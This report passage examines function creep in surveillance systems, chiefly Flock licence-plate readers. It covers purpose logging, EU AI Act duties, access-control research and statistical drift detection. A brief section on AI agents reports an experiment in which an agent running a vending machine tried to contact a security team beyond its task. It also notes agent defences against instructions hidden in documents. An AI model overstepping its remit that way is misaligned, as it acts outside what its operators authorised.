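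Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. This post-market monitoring mainly checks whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, so it is better suited to detecting a fall in accuracy than a new use in which the system performs well. Police forces can also withhold sensitive operational data, and the provider may need that data to notice a change of purpose.

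### The dates that moved

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

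The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 25, 26 and 27. It does not name Article 72, which is in another chapter. But Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before the same dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are delayed. The European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It no longer has to issue a binding template.

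Older systems get further relief. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A police force may find a new use for an old system without changing its design, so this test could miss a change that a baseline would catch.

### Binding a general-purpose model to a purpose

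A plate reader's purpose can be stated in one line. Ferrario suggests that ChatGPT's purpose could be answering questions, automating workflows or providing comfort on a bad day. Its technical function, generating text from a prompt, stays the same while people use it as a therapist or a stern reviewer of scientific papers. He therefore wants providers to document these roles too, as well as the uses they do not intend. But he concedes that the intended use of such systems is vague, that changes are hard to foresee and that the paperwork could become prohibitive.

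Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into an overall level of trustworthiness to make comparisons manageable. A fall from one level to the next would prompt a new assessment. This might stop regulators from reacting to every small dip, but it would do little against function creep, since a system can score just as well in a use that nobody approved. He treats a change of function as a separate test, which is more useful against function creep.

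Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose attaching the purpose to the model itself. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to recognise depression and anxiety from patients' voices. The patients volunteer their recordings to improve psychiatric care. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone to apply for a policy.

European data-protection law does little to stop the sale, and the patients can't object to it, because a properly anonymised model contains no personal data. The law applies again when the insurer scores a caller, but a caller who refuses consent may not get insurance.

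Under the proposal, people could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trained a model on another organisation's data would have to find out what those purposes were. Developers would also have to consider how others might use the model, and register it publicly if those possible uses included high-risk ones. For a registered model, an authority could refuse open release and require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved users send it queries. This would make the purpose easier to enforce, because the developer could cut off a user who departed from it.

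One objection is that a fixed purpose blocks useful reuse. Researchers often find things in large datasets that they were not looking for. The hospital's model might help a crisis line decide which caller to ring back first, and Obermeyer's audit of health-risk scores was also an unplanned use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their limit applies to the finished model and its uses, so researchers are still free to explore. Like Giam on TraceTogether, they also expect more people to take part if they trust the promise, which here is that no insurer will get the result.

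The proposal also depends on how broadly developers may state the purpose. One of the paper's examples is "medical care", which would probably allow the crisis line but might also allow a health insurer that calls its risk scoring "care management". The problem is harder for general-purpose models, because developers train them on text that millions of people wrote for countless reasons. The original purpose is then either impossible to state or so broad that it excludes nothing. The rule seems much better suited to narrow models built from data that people gave in return for a promise.

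For a general-purpose model, writing a baseline for each deployment is more practical. The council that bought a language model to summarise planning applications could list "summarising planning applications" as the purpose and "assessing objectors" as an excluded use, and allow a link only to the planning register. A question about which objectors might sue would then fall outside the baseline.

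AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to write down a purpose that would reveal a change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes a system has clear limits when it is deployed and fairly stable risks afterwards. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude offered to deliver goods in person and tried to contact the company's security team when told that it was a computer program. Its purpose, running the vending machine, was clear enough but did not specify whom it could contact.

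An agent's baseline should therefore list every tool and account the agent can use. If the council gives its planning assistant an email account, the change needs review even if the assistant's instructions stay the same, because the assistant could previously only summarise objections and can now write to the people who made them.

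## Recording and checking the purpose of each use

To compare actual use with its baseline, an organisation needs to record the purpose of every use in a form that somebody can check later. This is called purpose logging. Most systems already keep an audit log of who did what and when, but the purpose is harder to capture because a computer can't detect why someone ran a search.

### What a useful entry contains

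In *Purpose Control*, Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011) designed a hospital log with eight fields: the user, the user's role, the action, the record, the task, the case, the time and whether the action succeeded. The task and the case together describe the purpose. The task is a step of work, such as examining a patient, and the case identifies the treatment it belongs to. An auditor can therefore retrieve every action logged under one patient's treatment and read them in order.

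A plate-reader log also needs to show how far the search reached and what happened afterwards. Here are two entries from Alder Ferry, the invented town with twelve cameras:

| Field | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| User and role | Officer 12, patrol | Shared login "patrol" |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09.12 | 14 March 2026, 09.12 |
| Action and reach | Searched for one plate, 12 town cameras, past two days | Searched for one plate, every available network |
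| Purpose from the baseline | Find a vehicle reported stolen | Blank |
| Case number | 26-0417 | 1 |
| Reason in the officer's words | Owner reported theft at 07.50 | investigation |
| Result | One sighting, Mill Road, 08.31 | Not recorded |
| What happened next | Patrol recovered the car | Not recorded |

Someone who has never met Officer 12 can check the useful entry against the theft report and the patrol's records. The useless entry can't be checked this way because it would fit a murder inquiry, a search for someone's ex-wife or a noise complaint.

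### Purposes attached to the data

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) proposed storing the permitted uses of personal data in the database itself. In their example, one customer of an online bookseller lets the shop use her data only to complete her purchase, while another also wants book recommendations. The database stores these choices with each customer's records. For every purpose, it also lists which staff may see which details, who outside the company may receive them and when to delete them.

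An employee who queries the database has to state a purpose, and the database then makes three checks:

1. Before the query runs, it checks that the employee may act for that purpose and that the query asks only for details the purpose requires. Customer-service staff who ask for credit-card numbers get nothing.
2. While the query runs, it leaves out customers who did not agree to the purpose. A query for "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's.
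3. Before the employee sees the results, it compares the query with earlier ones for the same purpose.

The last check is meant to catch people like Mallory, a dishonest customer-service employee who tries to copy every customer's email address. Customer-service staff need those addresses to answer questions about orders, so the first two checks let her query through. But staff normally look up fewer than 1,000 records a day, so Mallory's query stands out.

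The proposal was only a sketch, but speed does not seem to be an obstacle to building it. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases*, by LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, reports tests in which enforcing such rules in an existing database reduced performance only slightly. A bigger weakness is that employees label their own queries. If a whole department slowly starts to label marketing queries "purchase", the third check, which learns what is normal from past queries, will come to treat them as normal.

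### A tree of purposes

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, made the labels more precise by arranging them in a tree. This is a cut-down version of theirs:

- General purpose
  - Administration
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct marketing
    - Third-party marketing

Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything beneath it in the tree, while prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything above and beneath it. A request for purpose *p* passes only if *p* ∈ *A* and *p* ∉ *B*, where *A* is the full set of purposes allowed under these rules and *B* is the full set prohibited.

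A customer might allow "general purpose" but prohibit "third-party marketing". The database would then allow a request for "administration", which falls under "general purpose" and isn't prohibited. It would refuse a request for "marketing", because that could include third-party marketing. An employee who wants to send the company's own offers would have to request "direct marketing".

The rule that blocks every purpose above a prohibited one is useful against function creep because it rules out vague reasons. If a town prohibited immigration enforcement and placed it under "investigation" in its purpose tree, the system would refuse any licence plate search labelled only "investigation".

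Users can still lie. Byun and colleagues admit that relying on stated purposes requires complete trust in users, and suggest that a system could instead infer the purpose from the context. For example, a shipping clerk who looks up an address in the shipping program during office hours is probably shipping something. But Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that a person's job is weak evidence of what they are doing at a given moment. A hospital may let its doctors open any record in case of an emergency, but a doctor can also use that access out of curiosity.

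### Replaying the log

Petković and colleagues try to detect false statements of purpose after the data has been accessed. In their example, a cardiologist called Bob is looking for patients for a clinical trial. If he gives "clinical trial" as his purpose, the hospital's system shows him only patients who have consented to research. He types "treatment" instead and sees many more. The system allows this because cardiologists do treat patients.

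To detect this, the hospital first writes down treatment as a series of steps with branches. A general practitioner examines the patient and either makes a diagnosis or refers the patient to a cardiologist, who may order scans, and so on until discharge. For each case in which somebody opened a patient's record, a program then goes through the case's log entries in order. It checks whether each entry could be the next step, given the entries before it. Several paths may fit the entries so far, so the program keeps track of all of them. When an entry fits none, it reports a possible violation.

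A patient called Jane appears in the log under two cases. In the first, her general practitioner refers her, Bob orders a scan, a radiologist carries it out, Bob makes a diagnosis and the general practitioner prescribes treatment. The program finds nothing wrong with this case. The second case contains one entry, in which Bob opens her record. Treatment at this hospital starts with a general practitioner, so this entry could not be the start of genuine treatment.

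Bob could try to fake the missing steps, but he would need colleagues to make entries under their own names. He could also reuse Jane's real case number, but that would work only when her treatment gave him a reason to read the record anyway.

Automation matters because there can be too many uses to check by hand. Staff at Geneva University Hospitals, for example, opened more than 20,000 records every day. But replay only suits work that follows steps someone can write down, which detective work often doesn't. It can also miss drift. If every cardiologist did what Bob did, an administrator might "correct" the description of treatment to include it, and the program would then stop flagging it. The description of the steps should therefore be part of the dated baseline.

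### Whether the action served a plan

Tschantz and colleagues argue that a person acts for a purpose if they choose the action while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't see the plan, but can work out what somebody who cared only about the stated purpose might have done, and compare this with the log.

In one example, a doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for a further test. He says he did this for treatment, but the auditor suspects he did it for the money. In the model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis nine times out of ten. Otherwise the doctor needs the practice's test, which works 80% of the time.

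In the model, a diagnosis is worth 12, multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12γ, while sending the X-ray to the doctor's practice first reduces this to 12γ². With γ at 0.9, the values are 10.8 and 9.72. A doctor who cared only about treatment would never choose the option with the lower value, so an auditor who finds that the doctor sent a clear X-ray to his practice has found a violation.

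If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best plan for both treatment and profit. The log would look the same for either purpose, so the audit is inconclusive. This method can prove some violations but almost never prove that someone obeyed the rules. Tschantz and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a doctor who does exactly what a good doctor would do is at least doing the right thing. They also conclude that it can be wiser to ban the conflict of interest, for example by forbidding doctors to refer patients to their own practices.

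An action can be for a purpose even if it is unnecessary or fails. If two specialists are equally good, the doctor doesn't need either one in particular, but sending the record to one of them still serves the diagnosis. The test is whether the plan would have worked just as well without that step.

The method assumes that people plan perfectly, so it will sometimes flag honest people who plan badly. It also works poorly when people have mixed motives, which are surely common in police work. Someone has to build a model, with probabilities and values, for each kind of task. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) uses a simpler test of whether the user is allowed to take an action for the stated purpose and whether that purpose can still be achieved.

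### A real case number with a false reason

Suppose someone in Alder Ferry reports a car stolen on Monday. The police find it on Wednesday and return it to its owner. On Friday an officer searches for its plate, types "stolen vehicle" and enters the correct case number.

A purpose tree would allow this search, because finding stolen vehicles is an allowed purpose. A program that only checked whether the case number existed would accept it too.

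Replay would flag the search because it came after the recovery. The expected steps are, in order, a report, an entry on the stolen-vehicle list, one or more searches, a recovery and the closing of the case.

The planning method would lead to the same conclusion through different reasoning. The purpose was to find the car, and the police had already found it before Friday's search. The car would be back with its owner even without that search, so the search cannot have been part of a sensible plan to find it.

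Neither method reveals the real reason, so somebody has to ask the officer. The officer may be following the owner, which would be individual misuse. The department may have begun checking whether people who report thefts are cheating their insurers, which would be institutional drift. It's also possible that the thief came back on Thursday night and nobody has filed the new report yet.

The two methods can also give different results. If someone searched every camera in the state for a car that passed the town hall a minute ago, the replay program would accept the search because searching is a valid step. The planning method could reject it because it also considers whether the other cameras would add useful information.

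### Purpose checks for AI agents

Much of the recent work on checking purposes concerns AI agents. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces this work back to Hippocratic databases and purpose trees. Agents make recording a purpose easier, because a user has to describe a task in words before the agent acts, and the log can include that description.

*The Task Shield* (2024) has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions contributes to what the user asked for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls this "action alignment". For example, a cooking assistant asked for recipes is allowed to search for vegetarian dinners but not to open the user's medical records. Tschantz and colleagues asked a similar question, but here a language model's judgement can replace the calculation.

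In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) turn each request into a short-lived certificate that lists what the agent may do. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the agent no longer sees the bulk export tool, even if the organisation allows exports for other jobs. An instruction hidden in a document can't restore the tool, because the certificate depends only on the user's own message. In trials with real models, the combined system completed no unsafe actions. It still accepted unsafe proposals at rates of about 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it did not carry out. Removing those drafts made the system much less useful.

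Another approach limits what an agent keeps. Suppose a user asks whether they have a meeting reminder. The agent reads a notification containing a name, an address and a phone number, but the user only wants a yes or no. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts the request into a small program that lets only the yes or no into the agent's memory. This reduces the risk of function creep, because nobody can later find a new use for details the agent didn't keep. In 1,200 test cases, the system completed the task while protecting privacy 83.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the best rival that also had strong privacy protection.

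Vague purposes also make it harder to authorise uses automatically. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) cites a test of PAuth, a system that works out permissions from the task. PAuth could authorise only 71 of the 100 original tasks without further input, because the rest were underspecified and needed the user's authorisation. It could authorise all 100 once the tasks were refined.

Most of these checks compare the agent's actions with the user's request. They do not test whether the organisation meant the system for such requests. If a council employee asks the planning assistant which objectors are likely to sue, the assistant can answer without straying from the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a related point about Task Shield, which tests whether an action is relevant but does not grant permission for it. In Zhu and Wang's design, the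 council could write its baseline's exclusions into the organisation's fixed policy, which a certificate can narrow but never widen.

An agent's log also has to record more than a log of plate searches does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction behind each action, the permissions in force, each tool's inputs and outputs, and any chain of delegation between agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that would let an investigator find, for instance, every action an agent took with a particular permission after its plan changed. When several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records consistent.

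### Flock's reason field

In the simplest design, users state their own purpose, as they do on a very large scale in Flock's network. The reason field began as an open text box, so users wrote the mix of revealing and vague entries that EFF found. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, records of misuse cases show that some officers often gave no details linking a search to an investigation.

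In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool that it said would block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in Illinois. In an email to California police, Flock Safety (2026) described a filter that has been used in California since July 2025. A search that contains a blocked keyword about immigration or reproductive healthcare returns no data.

The ACLU (2026) objects that officers quickly learned they could enter "investigation", or even "hehehe", as the reason for a search and the system would approve it. A list of forbidden words cannot catch vague or meaningless entries, and it shows users which words to avoid. Blocked searches are still worth logging because they show what someone tried to use the system for.

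In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers in California to choose an offence type from a list based on NIBRS, the FBI's categories for crime statistics. The company says this makes audit reports clearer and helps guard against prohibited uses. The ACLU replies that the list merely gives police acceptable purposes to pick from, whether or not the one they pick is true.

The list may also hide drift. An officer who would once have typed "music" now has to choose something like disorderly conduct. EFF found the noise complaints and the checks on job applicants because officers had described them in their own words. A fixed list alone would have made the log tidier but less informative. A form works better with both a text box and a list that includes "none of these".

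Since July 2025, Flock has let police departments require a case code for each search. In August 2026 its chief executive announced that every police search would need one by the end of the year (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator to review. Langley called the results from departments that already used codes "promising" but gave no figures. The ACLU asked how making an ineffective voluntary measure compulsory would improve it.

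In an interview, Langley gave critics the general reply that Flock "actually found cops that abused their power". This answers the charge that Flock ignores misuse better than it answers the point about "hehehe". Arrests show that a log can help to convict an officer, but they don't show that the reasons in it are generally true. Langley also said the company had not made the codes compulsory because it hoped local lawmakers would do so, but they had not. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the codes but said the law should require them.

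The ACLU is a little unfair to case codes, because a code can be compared with police records, unlike an entry such as "investigation". But Langley's announcement does not mention making that comparison, and without it an officer can make up a code or copy one from a colleague's case.

### Making a stated reason checkable

A police department can check each case number against its own records. The program should confirm that the case exists, was open at the time of the search, and concerns the vehicle or person the officer searched for, and that the officer was working on it. It can also copy the type of offence from the case file instead of letting the officer choose it.

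Matching searches to case files would catch an officer who invents a reason, but not a department that has changed what it does, because that department opens real cases for its new work. The deputies in Johnson County, Texas, had opened a death investigation, so their abortion search might well have passed. To notice drift, an auditor has to count the kinds of cases behind the searches and compare them with the baseline. The owner of the cameras can't do the matching when the search comes from elsewhere, since Prosser's police, for example, can't look inside a Texas case file. The department that runs the search would have to do the matching and include the type of offence with each search.

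Some questions about purpose need a person who can read the case file and talk to the officer. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a program that automatically checks logs against American health and financial privacy rules, but even that program leaves questions of purpose to other methods. Reviewers can't read every entry, so they need a sample. If one search in 100 falls outside the baseline, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. Random samples are therefore good at detecting a new habit but poor at detecting one rogue officer. Reviewers should add to the sample all emergency searches, all blocked searches and any search with a purpose that hasn't appeared before.

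The reviewer should not be the person who runs the system. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and some chiefs have been fired or criminally charged over misuse.

None of these checks works if someone can rewrite the log. A common protection is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes "music" to "burglary", that entry's hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from that point on, so the organisation should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests a public transparency log or ledger, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain. Such storage makes tampering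 evident, but it doesn't stop people from entering a false or meaningless purpose in the first place.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the systems operate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

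Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Omnibus postponed these duties along with the other duties in Articles 25 to 27.

None of the three articles requires a reason field. Even the minimum for biometric systems omits why anyone ran the search, so a deployer could comply fully and still have a log that is of little use for detecting drift. A separate EU directive on data protection in policing does require that logs of police look-ups make it possible to establish the justification. Six months of logs is also too little to compare one year's use with the next. A deployer that wants to make that comparison should at least keep monthly counts of each purpose for longer.

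### The privacy cost of the log

A detailed log contains sensitive data. The Texas deputies' note about an abortion helped expose what they were doing, but it also put a woman's medical history into police logs in other states. An AI agent's log may hold whole conversations and the contents of every document the agent opened. Logs can also be put to new uses, like any other data. For example, a manager might use the record of searches to rank officers by productivity.

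Organisations can reduce this privacy risk and still keep the checks. The log can record a case number instead of the details, which stay in the case file, where fewer people can read them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting selected fields, limiting access to the log by purpose and setting a date for deletion, though it says that logs shared between organisations need more work. Monthly counts, which are useful for finding drift, don't need names or number plates.

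Agrawal and colleagues suggested that people should also be able to see the log of who had looked at their data. If Mallory copied the bookseller's email addresses, a few customers would probably ask why someone had opened their records long after their last order. Police could not show people the log during an investigation without warning suspects, but they could do so afterwards. If a driver learned that an officer had searched for her car under "stolen vehicle" two days after she got it back, she would know better than any program that something was wrong.

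## Finding drift in the usage records

A driver can recognise one odd search for her own car. To notice that a whole department has started using its cameras for something new, somebody has to count searches. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the log's entries into categories of purpose.
2. Count each category every month.
3. Compare the counts with the declared purpose and, separately, with past use.
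4. Raise an alarm when a difference passes a level that the organisation set beforehand.
5. Have a person read the entries behind each alarm.

Reviewers need to compare usage records with both the declared purpose and past use, because each comparison can miss cases that the other detects. If a school district has used its cameras for the wrong purpose since it bought them, this month's records will look like last month's, and only a comparison with the declared purpose will reveal the problem. Comparison with past use is necessary when officers move from one permitted purpose to another, say from finding stolen cars to finding missing people, because every search still fits the declared purpose.

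*The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police agencies to audit their license plate searches monthly. A monthly audit can still miss drift if the auditor only looks for officers who broke the rules.

### Sorting the reasons

The simplest way to sort search reasons is by keyword. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) explains how a Florida newsroom studied the state highway patrol's searches during an immigration crackdown. The newsroom used logs of more than 4 million searches released by police in Danville, Illinois. It merged the files, removed duplicates, kept only the Florida agencies' searches and checked the reason field for "dhs", "homeland", "border patrol", "cbp", "ice" and "immigration". The highway patrol used these terms much more than other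 Florida agencies, especially during an operation in April 2025. An outside data journalist then repeated the analysis to check the numbers.

A search for "ice" also matches "police", so Suncoast Searchlight had to exclude those matches. "Office", "service" and "device" cause the same problem. An analyst can restrict the search to "ice" as a separate word, but it will then miss "ICEassist", and correctly spelled keywords will not find "imigration". Someone should therefore read samples of both the matching and the non-matching entries.

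Removing duplicates matters most to anyone who pools logs from several towns. A single nationwide search about loud music can leave an entry in the log of every department whose cameras it reached, so it could look like thousands of searches.

Language models can group reasons that share no words, such as "loud exhaust", "bass complaint" and "music". The closest work is on a different kind of police record. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes using a model to search British police incident logs for signs that somebody was vulnerable. The police force anonymised the logs, and the researchers removed automatic messages and split up long accounts, leaving 3,850 pieces of text from 2,977 incidents. The data was too sensitive to send to an outside company's servers, so the researchers ran a smaller model on local machines. The model did not always behave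 as they expected, and they had to correct its results statistically.

One such correction works as follows. Let *t* be the true share of searches in a category, *r* the share of those searches that the model recognises, and *f* the share of other searches that it wrongly adds. The share the model reports is then *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*), which gives

*t* = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a model labels 6% of searches as "noise". Staff check a sample by hand and find that the model correctly labels 90% of real noise searches but also wrongly labels 2% of other searches as noise. The true share is about (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 4.5%. Without this correction, an analyst would overstate the share of noise searches by about a third.

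The analyst should also use the same model and instructions for every period. If the vendor replaces the model in June, July's figures may jump even though officers are doing what they did in May. Changes to the form, such as Flock's list of offences in California, can cause similar jumps.

Many entries will fit no category. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that the firm's lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, revealed that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons entered for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". An analyst can put "stolen" in a category but should count the rest as "unclear" and keep them in the total. A rise in unclear reasons is also worth investigating, since staff may have begun using the system for a purpose they would rather not describe.

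### Buford's residency checks

The openly readable search log of Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 pupils, shows how far a use can grow. EFF found that between January 2025 and March 2026, the district's school police gave school residency verification, or just "RV", as the reason for more than 375 license plate searches. These made up more than half of their plate searches in that period, and three quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some of these searches covered more than 5,800 networks across the country, although their purpose was to check whether a family lived in Buford.

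A spokesperson said that Buford is "a highly sought-after district" with continuing residency fraud, and that Flock is one of the tools it uses to check addresses. Families who lie about their address do take places that the district's taxpayers fund, but the district does not need to know where else a family drives.

EFF gives totals and shares but no monthly counts, so the figures in this table are illustrative. They are based on an assumed total of 700 searches, 375 of them about residency, with the 2025 searches spread evenly over the year.

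| Period | All searches | Residency searches | Share | Comparison with declared purpose | Comparison with past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 47 | 23 | 49% | Alarm | Nothing to compare with |
| February to December 2025 | 513 | 247 | 48% | Alarm every month | No alarm |
| January to March 2026 | 140 | 105 | 75% | Alarm every month | Alarm |

The table is also based on an assumed baseline that limits the cameras to crimes and threats at the schools and excludes checks on where pupils live. An auditor using that baseline would have flagged the district in January 2025, when 23 searches were for an excluded use. Looking only for changes would have delayed this by a year, because the district's recorded uses stayed the same until then.

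The exclusion matters because a department can present residency checks as criminal investigations. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches about pupils at five schools in three months of 2025. They defended the searches by pointing out that a false statement of residency may be a felony. After EFF's enquiry, they added that they had searched only where they suspected a form was false, and promised to record such searches differently. All 35 would probably pass under a baseline that allowed "investigating crime", and an auditor who sees "residency" in a log can't tell from that word whether an officer suspected someone or was checking every new family.

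### Measuring the change

To decide whether the rise in 2026 could be chance, an analyst can use a test of two proportions. Let *x*₁ of *n*₁ searches concern residency in the first period and *x*₂ of *n*₂ in the second. The two shares are *p*₁ = *x*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *x*₂/*n*₂, and the share for both periods together is *p* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The test calculates

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

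The top of the fraction is the change in the share, and the bottom is the standard error, the typical size of the change that chance alone would produce. If the underlying share hasn't changed, *z* goes above 3 or below −3 about once in 370 comparisons.

With the illustrative Buford figures, *p*₁ is 270/560, or 48.2%, and *p*₂ is 105/140, or 75%. The combined share is 53.6% and the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The share rose by 26.8 points, so *z* is about 5.7, which is far too high to attribute to chance.

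The test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats every search as independent, and an officer who suspects a family may look up its car several times. If officers searched for each car four times on average, the effective sample would be a quarter as large and *z* would fall to about 2.8. The analyst can avoid this problem by counting cars instead of searches. The season may also matter, since schools probably check addresses most when families enrol. The fairest comparison for January to March 2026 is therefore with the same months of 2025.

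The test works well for a sudden jump but can miss a slow rise, because no month differs much from the one before. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. Each month the analyst calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this month's count, *μ* is the normal monthly count and *k* is a small allowance for chance variation. The running total *S* starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so low counts in earlier months do not offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

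Suppose police in the invented town of Alder Ferry run 200 searches a month, and the number with an unclear reason rises from its usual 10 to 14 and stays there. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about 3, so an alarm set to go off when the count is more than three times that far above normal would need 20 unclear searches in a month, and usually wouldn't go off. With *k* at 2 and *h* at 12, each month adds 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 to the total, which reaches 12 after six months and passes it in the seventh. Real counts would vary from month to month, so the alarm might come a few months earlier or later.

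Buford's normal count is 22.5 residency searches a month. With *k* at 1.7 and *h* at 17, a count of 35 in January 2026 would bring *S* to 10.8. Another 35 in February would bring it to 21.6, which is above *h*, so the chart would raise an alarm. The normal count must stay fixed for this to work, because recalculating it from the latest few months would gradually build the drift into it.

An organisation with many categories may want one number for the whole mix. The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether today's borrowers resemble the ones they built a credit score on, provides this:

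PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

For each category *i*, *p*ᵢ is its share in the baseline period and *q*ᵢ is its share now. A category adds nothing to the total if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. If Buford's searches fall into only two categories, "residency" and "other", the first contributes 0.12 and the second 0.20. The unrounded contributions add up to 0.31.

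PSI is poor at finding a new use while it is still small. If immigration searches grow from 0.1% of the total to 1%, the index is only about 0.02, although in a log of 100,000 searches that means 900 more immigration searches. The formula fails for a use that did not exist before, because it requires dividing by zero. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a tiny amount to the empty category, but for function creep it is simpler to list every new category separately and have someone read the entries.

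None of these measures shows why a share changed. Buford's residency share would also have risen if officers had run the usual number of residency checks but stopped looking for stolen cars. An analyst should therefore look at the raw counts alongside the shares.

### Setting the alarm and reviewing it

The alarm level can be a single search for a use that the baseline excludes, because the organisation promised not to do it and the problem is easier to discuss after one case than after hundreds. Comparisons with past use need a higher level to avoid too many false alarms. A department that checks 20 categories every month makes 240 comparisons a year. If it investigates every *z* above 2 or below −2, it will get about 11 false alarms a year on average even if nothing changes, compared with fewer than one if it uses a level of 3.

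A small department may need a quarter's worth of searches before its shares mean much. It should still read the entries for excluded uses every month, because this doesn't depend on statistics.

When an alarm sounds, the reviewer should first find out who ran the searches. If one officer ran nearly all of them, individual misuse is the more likely explanation. If most of the department ran them, and particularly if the searches began after a meeting, a new contract or an order from a supervisor, the department has probably taken on a new task. The reviewer should also check whether a form, a keyword list or a feature changed that month, because such a change is often the cause.

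### Audit Assistance

Flock reassures its customers partly by offering Audit Assistance, an optional feature launched in April 2026 that reviews searches automatically. The launch release, published in Police Magazine as *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), describes the feature as continuously monitoring activity for search patterns "outside an agency's typical usage". Flock conceded in the release that auditing had until then been manual, tedious and reactive.

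Most known examples of what the tool flags concern one user's behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they include repeated searches for one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Kantra (2026) adds the case of an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers. Flock refuses to publish the full criteria because it says they would help bad actors avoid detection. That is a fair point about stalkers, since an officer who knew how many searches trigger an alarm would stay below that number. But without the full criteria, a town can't check whether they take the purpose of a search into account at all. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" and said the tool should not replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

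By August 2026 about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had switched it on, and the company said the rest would have to by the end of the year. Langley also announced lockouts, which suspend a user whose searches meet set criteria until an administrator reviews them. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* describes the lockouts as part of the new controls, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Flock was still considering them. A lockout could stop a stalker after ten searches instead of six hundred. It also makes false alarms more harmful, because a detective may lose access during a kidnapping investigation.

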